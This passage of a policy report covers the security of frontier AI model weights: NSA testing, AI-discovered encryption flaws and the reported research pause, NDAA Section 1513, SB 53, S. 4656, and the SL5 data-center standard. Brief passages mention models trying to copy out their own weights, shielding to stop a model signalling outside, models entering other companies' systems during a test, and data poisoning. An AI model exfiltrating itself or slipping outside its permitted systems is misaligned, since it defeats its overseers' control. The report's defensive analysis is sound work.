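The order leaves several important points to the framework, including what "access" means. It could mean a copy of the weights on a government computer, or an account through which officials send the model questions while it stays on the developer's machines. The second arrangement is much safer, though it limits what the testers can examine. The order also doesn't specify how long agencies may keep the model's answers, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with the NSA's decision.

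The NSA has wanted access to all models, but the order provides for access only to covered ones. There is a reasonable technical argument for wider access. Hacking skill may be a by-product of general progress, so a developer may not suspect that a model would pass a secret threshold. If companies submit only the models they are worried about, the NSA will miss those that are unexpectedly good at hacking.

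But developers train many versions of each model, and every additional test takes skilled staff time and gives more people access to an unreleased system. The NSA could start with a short test of every major model, run on the developer's own machines, and ask for the full 30 days only if the results were worrying.

Before the order, the Commerce Department's center had voluntary testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute, and agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) understates the center's earlier work when it calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

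The center's tests are unclassified and cover dangers besides hacking, such as help with biological weapons. Its staff can therefore discuss their methods with academics and foreign partners more easily than the NSA can. Under the order, the Commerce Department is only one of the departments the lead agencies consult. That limited role may be realistic for an office as small as the center, but it moves the most sensitive testing to the NSA, which publishes much less about its work.

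### The weaknesses in encryption

In December 2026, the public got a first look at how the developers and the NSA handle a discovery that both want to keep from China. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

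VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's center that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

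Some later events are known only from anonymous sources. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, two people familiar with the matter said all three companies had paused this research at the NSA's request. VandeHei was less sure that all three had.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October | Anthropic puts its AI-powered cryptography research on hold, according to one of Reuters' sources |
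| November | Google's research comes to a near standstill, according to both |
| December 2 | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announce that AI companies have disclosed weaknesses; the NSA urges a faster switch to post-quantum encryption |
| December 3 | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause |
| December 5 | The two companies publish their joint statement, which doesn't mention a pause |
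| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering new rules for such research |
| December 8 | The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down |

These findings are as hard to guard as any other know-how, since one researcher could memorize a mathematical method and leave with it. They would also stay valuable for years. NSA (2026) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. A spy who stole a working method could use it on that stored information even after everyone had switched to better encryption.

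Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They are limiting the details to a small group, the sort of compartmentalization RAND recommends for a company's most valuable know-how. The companies haven't disclosed how many people are in that group or where they keep the files, so outsiders can't judge how secure the findings are.

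### The reported pause and the NSA's denial

The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei wrote that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

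If that was the reason, the NSA doubted that the companies could keep the results safe. That was fair, given the outside ratings of both companies and the October breach of Anthropic's Slack. Producing fewer secret results is the quickest precaution while a company can't yet protect them.

On December 8 the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies to defend them against foreign spies "while simultaneously advancing research that improves national security" (The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026)). In the version Lotz quoted, the agency added that its help would let companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence".

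This doesn't clearly deny the pause, because the NSA could have asked three companies to stop work in one narrow field and still believe it was not slowing technology in general. Sam Altman of OpenAI came closer to confirming that the government had stepped in. He said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to determine who sees what, and when.

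The NSA's claim to be defending the companies is also hard to assess, because the agency did not say in its statement whether it was searching the developers' networks for intruders, briefing their security teams or mainly giving advice. The NSA has the right skills, and its website now lists a Super Intelligence Security Center within the office that works with private companies. The distillation advisory of September and the testing guidance of October are public examples of federal advice, but neither shows what the NSA does inside a company.

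### What the episode achieved and what it cost

The disclosure went fairly well. The companies told the government about their findings rather than publishing them for the prestige or keeping quiet, and the government warned the people who have to fix the problem. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA has issued guidance telling operators of the most sensitive networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. The NSA and its partners issued their joint statement on the same day, and VandeHei reports that the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

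Other experts learned much less. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, had published only one statement, which named no algorithms, and that the experts who knew more had, as he understood it, promised to keep quiet. A bank's engineers therefore knew that some of the encryption in use was flawed, but had to guess whether theirs was. Naming the weak algorithm would have shown every attacker with a good AI model where to look, so officials had a reason to be vague. The guidance still partly revealed the weakness to anyone who read its list of methods to remove.

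The pause also took time away from American researchers. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to it, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough because the 90 days refers to AI models in general, and a Chinese team with an equally good model would still have to find the same weaknesses.

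Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

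They are right about the long run. A short delay could still be worthwhile if defenders used it to replace the weak encryption, but a few months is too short to replace all of it. Two of the richest technology companies in the world need until mid-2027 to finish switching their systems, and many hospitals and small businesses will need longer. The NSA also warned that some devices have encryption built into their hardware that owners may be unable to update. And while research is paused, researchers can't tell defenders what else is weak.

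### The rules under consideration

The NSA has shown the companies proposed rules, according to Reuters. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, developers would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

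Clearances make more sense here than for AI research in general, because a small team can do the work and the secret is unusually dangerous. They would still exclude many good cryptographers who aren't U.S. citizens, and one of Reuters' sources said that some foreign researchers might have their own work classified and lose access to it. Researchers in that position might well take their knowledge to jobs abroad.

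Reuters said a clearance requirement could be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs. A new method for breaking encryption would be easier to restrict, at least until someone else discovered it, because few people need one, whereas millions wanted to use those programs.

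### Objections to the NSA's role

Critics have good reason to complain that much of the arrangement is secret. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't identify the models or explain what "rejected" means, so the claim is hard to check. The NSA has to keep its test questions secret, because otherwise developers could train models to pass or fail them and foreign intelligence services would learn what the agency worries about. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules. The agencies could keep the questions secret and still publish how long they may keep a model, who may use it and how a developer can appeal. They could also report each year how many models they tested and how many releases they asked companies to delay.

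The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, and knowing about a weakness in encryption helps with both. With a first look at every important finding, it could be tempted to delay a warning while it used the weakness against other countries. Soghoian writes that many cryptographers regard the agency as a malicious actor. They have particular reason to distrust it because documents leaked in 2013 led many to conclude that the NSA had planted a backdoor in a published encryption standard.

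In this case the NSA told the public to move away from the weak encryption, and Soghoian acknowledges that the agency was the most useful source of technical information. VandeHei judges that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption emergency. But one good decision doesn't remove the temptation. A deadline would help. For instance, developers could be allowed to warn the makers of affected software after 30 days unless officials outside the NSA agreed to an extension. Because the order mentions requirements on "use", a developer could also insist that the government only test its model, and not hack with it.

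Sharing a model with the government also gives thieves another place to steal it from. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and the WannaCry attack soon used one of them to disable computers around the world. If a developer has a 10 percent chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year, and a government copy has a separate 2 percent chance of being stolen, the combined risk is 11.8 percent. Sharing then makes the model safer only if the government's help reduces the developer's own risk to about 8 percent or less.

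Government testers can avoid most of the added risk by working on the developer's machines, so that there is no second copy of the weights. Their reports would still need protection, because a list of what each model can break would help a spy choose a target. For findings like those in December, the NSA's classified network may well be safer than a company's messaging service. The order also encourages access for trusted partners, including hospitals, small banks and local utilities, many of which have weak security. Someone who stole a hospital's login couldn't copy the weights, but could use the model until the developer noticed.

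The last objection is that a company may not feel free to refuse. When the NSA calls, a developer's chief executive may think of the company's contracts and data-center plans even if no official has threatened them. Skadden thinks the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and the full title of Ropes & Gray's piece describes it as having "mandatory implications". *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) refers readers to an analysis of the order called "AI Governance by Phone Call".

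Defenders of the order can point out that it explicitly refuses to create a license. Companies may also cooperate because they agree with the government, as Altman seems to on encryption, or because they don't want to be responsible for a disaster. But when a request is private, outsiders can't tell whether a company complied for these reasons or under pressure. A request made by phone also gives a developer little to challenge in court, unlike a formal rule. The NSA could answer much of this criticism by putting each request for a pause in writing, stating any legal basis and an end date, and sending a copy to the congressional intelligence committees.

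## Defense contracts and state law as sources of security requirements

The June order lets each developer decide how well to protect its models. A government customer can demand more by writing security measures into a contract and no longer buying from a company that ignores them. In December 2025, Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defense policy law, which told the Pentagon to write such measures into its contracts.

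### What Section 1513 requires

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress ordered the secretary of defense to develop a security framework for AI systems that the Pentagon acquires. The framework covers the whole system, including source code, model weights, training data, evaluation software and details of how it was built. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host such a system under an agreement with the department have to follow the framework. A developer that sold the Pentagon access to a model would therefore have to protect the weights on its own servers and the know-how behind them, and a cloud company that hosted the model for the Pentagon would also have duties under the framework.

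The section doesn't cover a stronger model that the developer keeps for its own research, because the Pentagon hasn't acquired it. That model would benefit only where it shares servers or methods with the one the Pentagon acquired.

The framework must address these risks, among others:

- threats to and from the department's own workforce, including insiders
- counterfeit parts and poisoned training data in the supply chain
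- tampering by adversaries
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data

It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The item on insiders mentions only the Pentagon's workforce, so the items on theft or tampering would have to cover a dishonest engineer at a developer. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reads the section more broadly in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), saying it could help against insiders who poison a model's training data.

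The secretary must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest attackers most. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the federal systems used for work such as intelligence, military command and handling classified information. Anthropic wrote in August that no frontier developer could stop the most capable state attackers. If the Pentagon applied the strictest requirements in full, it might therefore find that nobody qualified to sell to it, and would then have to phase the requirements in or grant exceptions.

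Section 1513 also requires the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. If an isolated research network would halve the risk of theft but delay each new model by three months, the secretary would have to consider both effects. The law doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable, so the decision depends heavily on who holds the office.

To make the framework binding, the secretary must amend the Pentagon's purchasing regulations "or take other similar action". Contracting officers would then put a security clause into the relevant contracts. A company that broke the clause could lose its contract, and if it knowingly lied about its compliance, the government could sue it for three times the damage under the False Claims Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), expects the rules to influence security well beyond defense,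 since the Pentagon buys so much. But the firm notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules.

### What the Pentagon has done since

The only fixed date in Section 1513 was June 16, 2026, when the Pentagon's status update to the congressional defense committees was due. The Pentagon did not have to publish it. In July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, still treated the framework as future work and advised outside experts to look for chances to contribute.

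They also doubted that the Pentagon would give security much weight against speed. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued an AI strategy memo with lines such as "speed wins". On June 5, a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to change its purchasing to adopt the most advanced models quickly. Neither document rules out strict security, but an official who must adopt new models within months has little reason to add a requirement that developers can't yet meet.

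Two related sections of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act may provide some of the content for security requirements. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the AI systems the Pentagon itself uses, and a review of current practices that was due by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The NSA's guidance would be the better source for protecting weights, because it is based on what foreign states do.

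### The certification program it builds on

Congress wanted the framework to extend existing Pentagon programs where feasible, and named one of them, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The program checks whether defense contractors protect the sensitive but unclassified information they handle for the government. Contractors had long been under a duty to protect it, but in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they did so inconsistently. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, describes three levels:

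| Level | Information it protects | Security requirements | Who was to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defense-related; otherwise the company itself |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110 plus 24 more | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

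The first phase began in November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. In the second phase, starting on November 10, 2026, many contractors would have needed a certificate from an outside firm to win new work. On July 13 the Pentagon suspended that phase. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses and said there weren't enough assessors to do the work by November, according to Lopez (2026), in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. (The War Department is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

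The Pentagon had estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000. According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, only about $31,000 of that was the assessor's fee, and the rest was the company's own time and documentation. The Pentagon left out the cost of fixing a weak network, because contractors were supposed to have met the underlying requirements since 2017.

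The shortage of assessors was easy to foresee. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that the Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies but that there were only around 100 assessors in May, when experts thought it needed thousands. If just a quarter of those companies needed an outside assessment every three years, each assessor would have to complete more than three a week. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage, and that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose.

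For now, contractors at Levels 1 and 2 assess themselves, although the Department of War's *About CMMC* says the government will also carry out selected assessments. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that a task force received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of them in favor of the pause. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

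### Cost, delay and paperwork

The cost problem mostly doesn't apply to frontier AI developers. A machine shop may have to choose between compliance and hiring an engineer, as one contractor described his position in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model could easily afford a $102,000 assessment. Its main expense would be the security itself, such as new hardware and slower research. Pentagon assessors could also inspect every frontier developer without outside firms, because there are so few.

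Delay is a more serious concern. Congress called for the certification program in the defense law for fiscal year 2020, and the first phase began nearly six years later. At that pace, requirements under Section 1513 would reach contracts in late 2031, when the models the Pentagon buys today will be long out of date. The phrase "other similar action" appears to let the Pentagon avoid this delay by negotiating security terms with a handful of developers now and writing the general rule later.

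Companies can also end up producing paperwork instead of improving security. The task force's questions, listed by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), included which controls impose the greatest burden for limited improvement and whether self-assessments improve security in practice. Davies wants the program to depend less on checks made at a single point in time. A developer that passed in January could add a new cloud provider in March and not be checked again for almost three years.

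CMMC also would not normally cover the weights of a model that a developer trained for its commercial customers. It protects controlled information, which GAO explains does not include information a company keeps in its own systems unless that information came from the government or was created for the government. A developer could meet all 110 requirements on the network that holds Pentagon documents and leave its weights poorly guarded on another network. More rules about documents would not fix this, so the Pentagon has to write requirements for the weights themselves, as Section 1513 allows.

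Supporters of CMMC think the pause is a mistake. Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is no time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, insists that nothing can replace outside assessment. The record supports the Cyber AB on this point, since the Pentagon created the program because contractors' own assurances had proved unreliable.

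For a frontier developer, requiring fewer documents and more testing would probably work best. Pentagon specialists could try to copy a harmless file, as large as the model weights, out of the protected network and record how far they got before anyone noticed. They could repeat the test without warning. The Pentagon would learn much more from the result than from a policy stating that the company monitors outgoing data.

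### Facility clearance

Companies that handle classified information work under an older and stricter system. To get a facility clearance, a company needs a federal agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for work that requires classified access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines who owns and controls the company, and certain senior managers must obtain personal clearances. If foreign investors have too much influence, the agency can require changes, such as a board of cleared American citizens to separate the investors from the classified work.

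After that, the company must run an insider-threat program, report suspicious contacts and accept government security reviews. The arrangement addresses several weaknesses of CMMC. Government staff check compliance, the duties continue between inspections, and the company has a counterintelligence office to call.

A facility clearance protects classified information, but a commercial model's weights usually aren't classified. If a developer installs a model on a classified military network, the government's rules cover that copy. The original stays in the developer's ordinary data centers, where a spy would have more reason to target it. Protecting every copy would require either classifying the weights or writing similar rules for unclassified weights. Classification would shut most foreign researchers out of the work and make it very hard to sell the model to the public. Rules for unclassified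 weights would be more practical, and the Pentagon could borrow the clearance system's ownership review, insider-threat program and inspections.

### Developers the Pentagon can't reach

All these requirements depend on a company wanting the Pentagon's business. In mid-2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If one of these agreements required a $300 million safeguard, the developer could save money by giving up the contract, though it might still accept for the sake of its reputation or influence in Washington.

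A developer's relationship with the Pentagon can break down quickly, as Anthropic's did in February 2026 in a dispute over contract terms. Basumallik and colleagues note that the department's policy on autonomous weapons featured prominently in the dispute. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not how well Anthropic secured it. But if such a dispute ends a developer's contracts, the Pentagon can no longer use them to demand better security, even though foreign spies want the model as much as before.

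By December Anthropic was working with the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, on the weaknesses in encryption. That cooperation alone would not bring the company under Section 1513, because the section applies only to AI systems that the department acquires. It would apply if the NSA or another part of the department bought access to Claude directly from Anthropic. Anthropic's position would be less clear if the department bought access through another contractor, because the definition of a covered company doesn't mention subcontractors.

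### What California requires

State law applies whether or not a developer sells to the government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main security duty on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The framework must therefore address both theft of the weights and secret changes to them, whether by employees or hackers. "Unreleased" most naturally refers to the weights, so the requirement should cover a model that customers can use but not download.

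The developer must follow its framework, review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with the reasons for it. It may redact details that would endanger its security or trade secrets if published, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security. A company complies with the law if it promises to resist only amateurs and keeps that promise, but may violate it by promising to resist criminal gangs and falling short. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for the largest developers, though a company found to have lied about its security could also lose customers.

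The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision. If the theft later led to deaths, the report would come too late to help other developers defend themselves.

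### Attempts to override state law

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congressional negotiators later considered overriding state AI laws in the fiscal 2026 defense bill but dropped the idea shortly before the bill passed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. In July 2026 Basumallik and colleagues thought Congress could use the 2027 defense bill to try again to override state AI laws.

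The case for a single federal rule is reasonable, since a developer may have data centers in several states and attackers abroad, and states have no intelligence services to warn it. But if Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it with other security duties, developers that don't sell to the Pentagon would no longer be subject to one of the few laws that hold them to what they publish about securing their model weights. A federal law could keep California's publication duty and add a minimum security standard for the most capable models.

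### Reporting the theft of weights

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would give the Pentagon much earlier warning of security incidents. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on June 2, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon would designate frontier models that matter for national security, and companies that develop or provide those models to the Pentagon would have to report certain incidents, including theft or attempted theft of weights and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out.

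The contract clause would require a company to report incidents involving any AI model it develops, trains or hosts, including models the Pentagon doesn't use. The theft of its strongest unreleased model would therefore count. In this respect the bill goes further than Section 1513. New contracts would include the clause from 30 days after the bill became law, and the Pentagon would have to add it to existing contracts within 90 days.

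The table applies SB 53 and the bill to one hypothetical theft and three past incidents, assuming each developer had a contract the bill covers.

| Incident | SB 53 | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|
| A spy copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 72 hours |
| An employee changes Grok's system prompt without approval | No report | Report within 72 hours |
| Google's models enter three companies' systems during a test | Probably no report | Probably a report within 7 days |
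| Linwei Ding takes Google's chip designs | No report | Probably only with evidence that he was acting for a foreign adversary |

The bill requires the department to pass reports to the NSA's AI Security Center, which could then warn other developers about an incident like Google's.

The Ding case shows a gap in the duty, which for sensitive information other than weights depends largely on whether the thief was working for a foreign adversary. A company rarely knows that within 72 hours, and in Ding's case a judge threw out the espionage convictions after a full trial. It would be better to base the duty on what was taken and leave the Pentagon and the FBI to find out who the thief was working for.

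Two provisions also appear to set different deadlines for reporting evidence of a serious vulnerability that could let someone steal weights, one of 72 hours and the other of seven days. The Pentagon could settle this in the guidance the bill requires. It should also set a sensible reporting threshold, because developers now use AI to find large numbers of software flaws, and analysts who received a report on each one could easily miss the report of an actual theft.

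Companies may worry that the reports would leak. The bill requires procedures to protect trade secrets and information about vulnerabilities, but each report would go to at least six offices in the department, and a notice would go to two congressional committees within a week. As with safety reports from staff, the technical details could follow separately. The reporting section contains no penalty, so the Pentagon would have to rely on its usual remedies for breach of contract.

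S. 4656 will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it or put its text into another bill. The defense bill is the natural choice because the Armed Services Committee also writes the Senate's version. In July 2026 the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 bill were still under negotiation. They included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, according to Basumallik and colleagues. This reporting would help the Pentagon learn from failures in the AI systems it runs, but a separate requirement would be needed to make developers report the theft of their model weights by a spy.

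## The plan for data centers that could withstand a leading state

Contracts and laws can require a developer to keep out the strongest intelligence services, but Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that no frontier developer could do so. This is partly because the buildings, chips and staff take years to prepare. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft dated March 2026, sets out the work developers would have to start now to have defenses against these services by 2028 or 2029.

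The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wrote the draft with security engineers from AI developers, data center companies and government. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The group wants developers that have made the preparations to be able to keep working as they do now, then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding that they need to.

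### Why the draft starts with buildings, chips and people

The draft is based on NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls that federal agencies use. It repeats the catalog's wording for each control and adds what SL5 would require, so a company that already follows the catalog can see what is new. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends this approach until AI data centers have a standard of their own. It warns that monitoring tools built for ordinary company networks may not keep up with the amount of data AI systems move.

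The first version of the plan covers only work with a long lead time. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't easily add radio shielding to the walls of a finished data center, or a new circuit to a chip it has already bought. Later versions are supposed to add the rest, including most of the controls in existing high-security government standards.

The plan is mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research without human help. It assumes that such a model would be worth more to its maker as a researcher than as a product, which is why the network it describes has no internet connection and so can't serve customers.

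This isolated network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights of the most sensitive models and the machines that have to read them, for example to train or run a model. Researchers work in the rest of the network, which can extend to an office in another city. Each company decides which of its models need this protection, regardless of what the NSA has designated.

### Five of the controls

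The simplest control is a physical limit on how much data can leave each weight enclave. RAND lists a limit of this kind for SL4, and it holds even if an intruder controls all the software. The draft lets each company set its own limit and suggests ways to keep useful traffic small, such as removing a model's working notes from its answers before they leave the enclave.

A company has to plan for this limit early because it affects where the company can train. Suppose the limit is about 50 kilobits per second, which would let a thief take a tenth of a two-terabyte model in a year. If the company split a training run between two cities, the two halves would have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model, and an exchange of that size would take ten years. The standard therefore requires each enclave to fit in one facility and has staff carry larger amounts of data on encrypted drives.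 It speculates that some kinds of training could work with one such delivery a day. A developer that has already spread its chips over several sites would have to reorganize them or find new training methods.

The rooms follow the government's rules for places where people handle intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier against sound and radio signals. Wireless devices are forbidden, and visitors pass through two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. In weight enclaves, the racks of computers also sit in metal enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. This is meant to stop a spy outside from reading the faint signals from the equipment, and to stop an advanced AI model from using them to communicate with someone outside. Architects have to design the shielding and power filters into the building.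 The plan leaves open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

The requirements for AI chips are meant to protect against an attacker who controls the computer a chip is plugged into. The chip must block that computer from reading its memory, encrypt whatever it sends to other chips, and run only code with a valid signature. It must also prevent an attacker from copying data out by combining approved operations in a particular order. Developers have to request these features before the chipmaker finishes the design, years before the chips arrive. At the time of the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the main processor for part of this protection. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's newer Rubin chips encrypt data across a whole rack, which would close some of the gap if the feature works as advertised.

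The staffing rules are meant to guard against planted and bribed employees. They sort jobs into five levels by how close the work comes to the weights. Everyone fills out a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire for government security clearances. People at the top level also go through interviews, intensive monitoring and a new check every 13 months. Only they may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and they must always be with at least one other authorized person.

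Finding enough of these people takes time. Keeping two of them in one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees, before allowing for vacations or escorting visitors. The completed questionnaires would also be worth stealing. Lohn cites China's theft of records from the government's personnel office, which included the SF-86 forms of millions of people. A private company also can't check the answers against intelligence files, so the authors leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

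Screening outside data is the control least certain to work. New training text would stay in a separate staging area while software checked it for poisoned examples and people reviewed whatever the software flagged. According to the plan, the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The staging area is easy enough to build, but effective screening depends on research that may not succeed.

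### How confidential computing works

A developer can encrypt its weights on disk and while they travel, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. On an ordinary machine, an administrator or a hacker with the same powers can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who looks at that memory sees only scrambled data.
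2. As the protected area starts up, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it. The AI chip does the same for its own built-in software.
3. The hardware signs these fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer put there. The result, known as an attestation, is proof of which software is running on which chip.
4. The developer's key server, a separate machine, checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with those of the versions it has approved.
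5. If everything matches, the server sends the key to the weights in a form that only the protected area can open. The weights are decrypted there and nowhere else.

If a technician changes the software so that it saves a copy of the weights, the software's fingerprint changes and the server does not send the key. *PAL*M* (2026) describes how the processor and the AI chip must each provide their own attestation, because the protected area shouldn't trust a chip before checking its attestation.

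Anthropic and Irregular have published a joint white paper on running models this way. Developers also have a commercial reason to build such systems. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that the same protections keep customers' questions private, so a hospital, for example, might pay for a system that also makes the weights harder to steal.

An attestation proves that the approved software is running, but not that it is free of flaws. Someone who finds a flaw may still get data out, which is why the standard allows so little software into a weight enclave.

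The better-known weakness is physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that someone who controlled a machine's operating system and could attach a small device to its memory could defeat the protection. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* notes that developers already use the technology to train proprietary AI models. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack was cheap and worked against the latest products of all three big chipmakers. Intel (2025) responded that it still considers such attacks outside what its product is meant to stop. SecurityWeek reports that AMD took the same view, and that the researchers could also break the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.

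A broken attestation may be worse than a leak from one machine, because a thief who can forge an attestation may get the key server to send the weights' key to his own machine. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to particular machines it has installed in guarded rooms. Confidential computing protects the weights from people who break in over the network. It therefore works best together with the locks, guards and tamper-proof hardware in the draft, which protect the machines from people who walk in.

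### A simpler data center for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a different kind of facility, which would only run models that a developer has already trained. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Data would pass through diodes, devices that physically allow traffic in only one direction, and engineers would mathematically prove that the most critical parts behave as designed.

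*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a similar design that gives up networking, constant availability and the ability to change the software. Few people would work on site, and staff would tightly control what anyone brought in. An intelligence agency could submit a batch of documents and wait for the analysis, but a programmer couldn't use the facility as a coding assistant.

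Comer (of RAND) and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". This challenges the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which starts from a general catalog and adds controls. Comer and Young are probably right about running a finished model, which needs little software and few changes. But engineers doing research constantly change the code, so a facility with fixed software would be nearly useless to them.

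RAND thinks its facility can be built today with proven technology. In 2024 it had expected the critical measures for SL5 to take about five years, so this is progress for running models, though not for training them. But the claim covers only the technology, because RAND still recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes.

### What government would do

The most detailed plan for government's part is the two-to-three-year program that IFP published. Its author, Sella Nevo, was also the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on weights. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, divides the work among agencies that already have much of the expertise:

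| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Find flaws in the software that AI companies depend on | The NSA and CISA |
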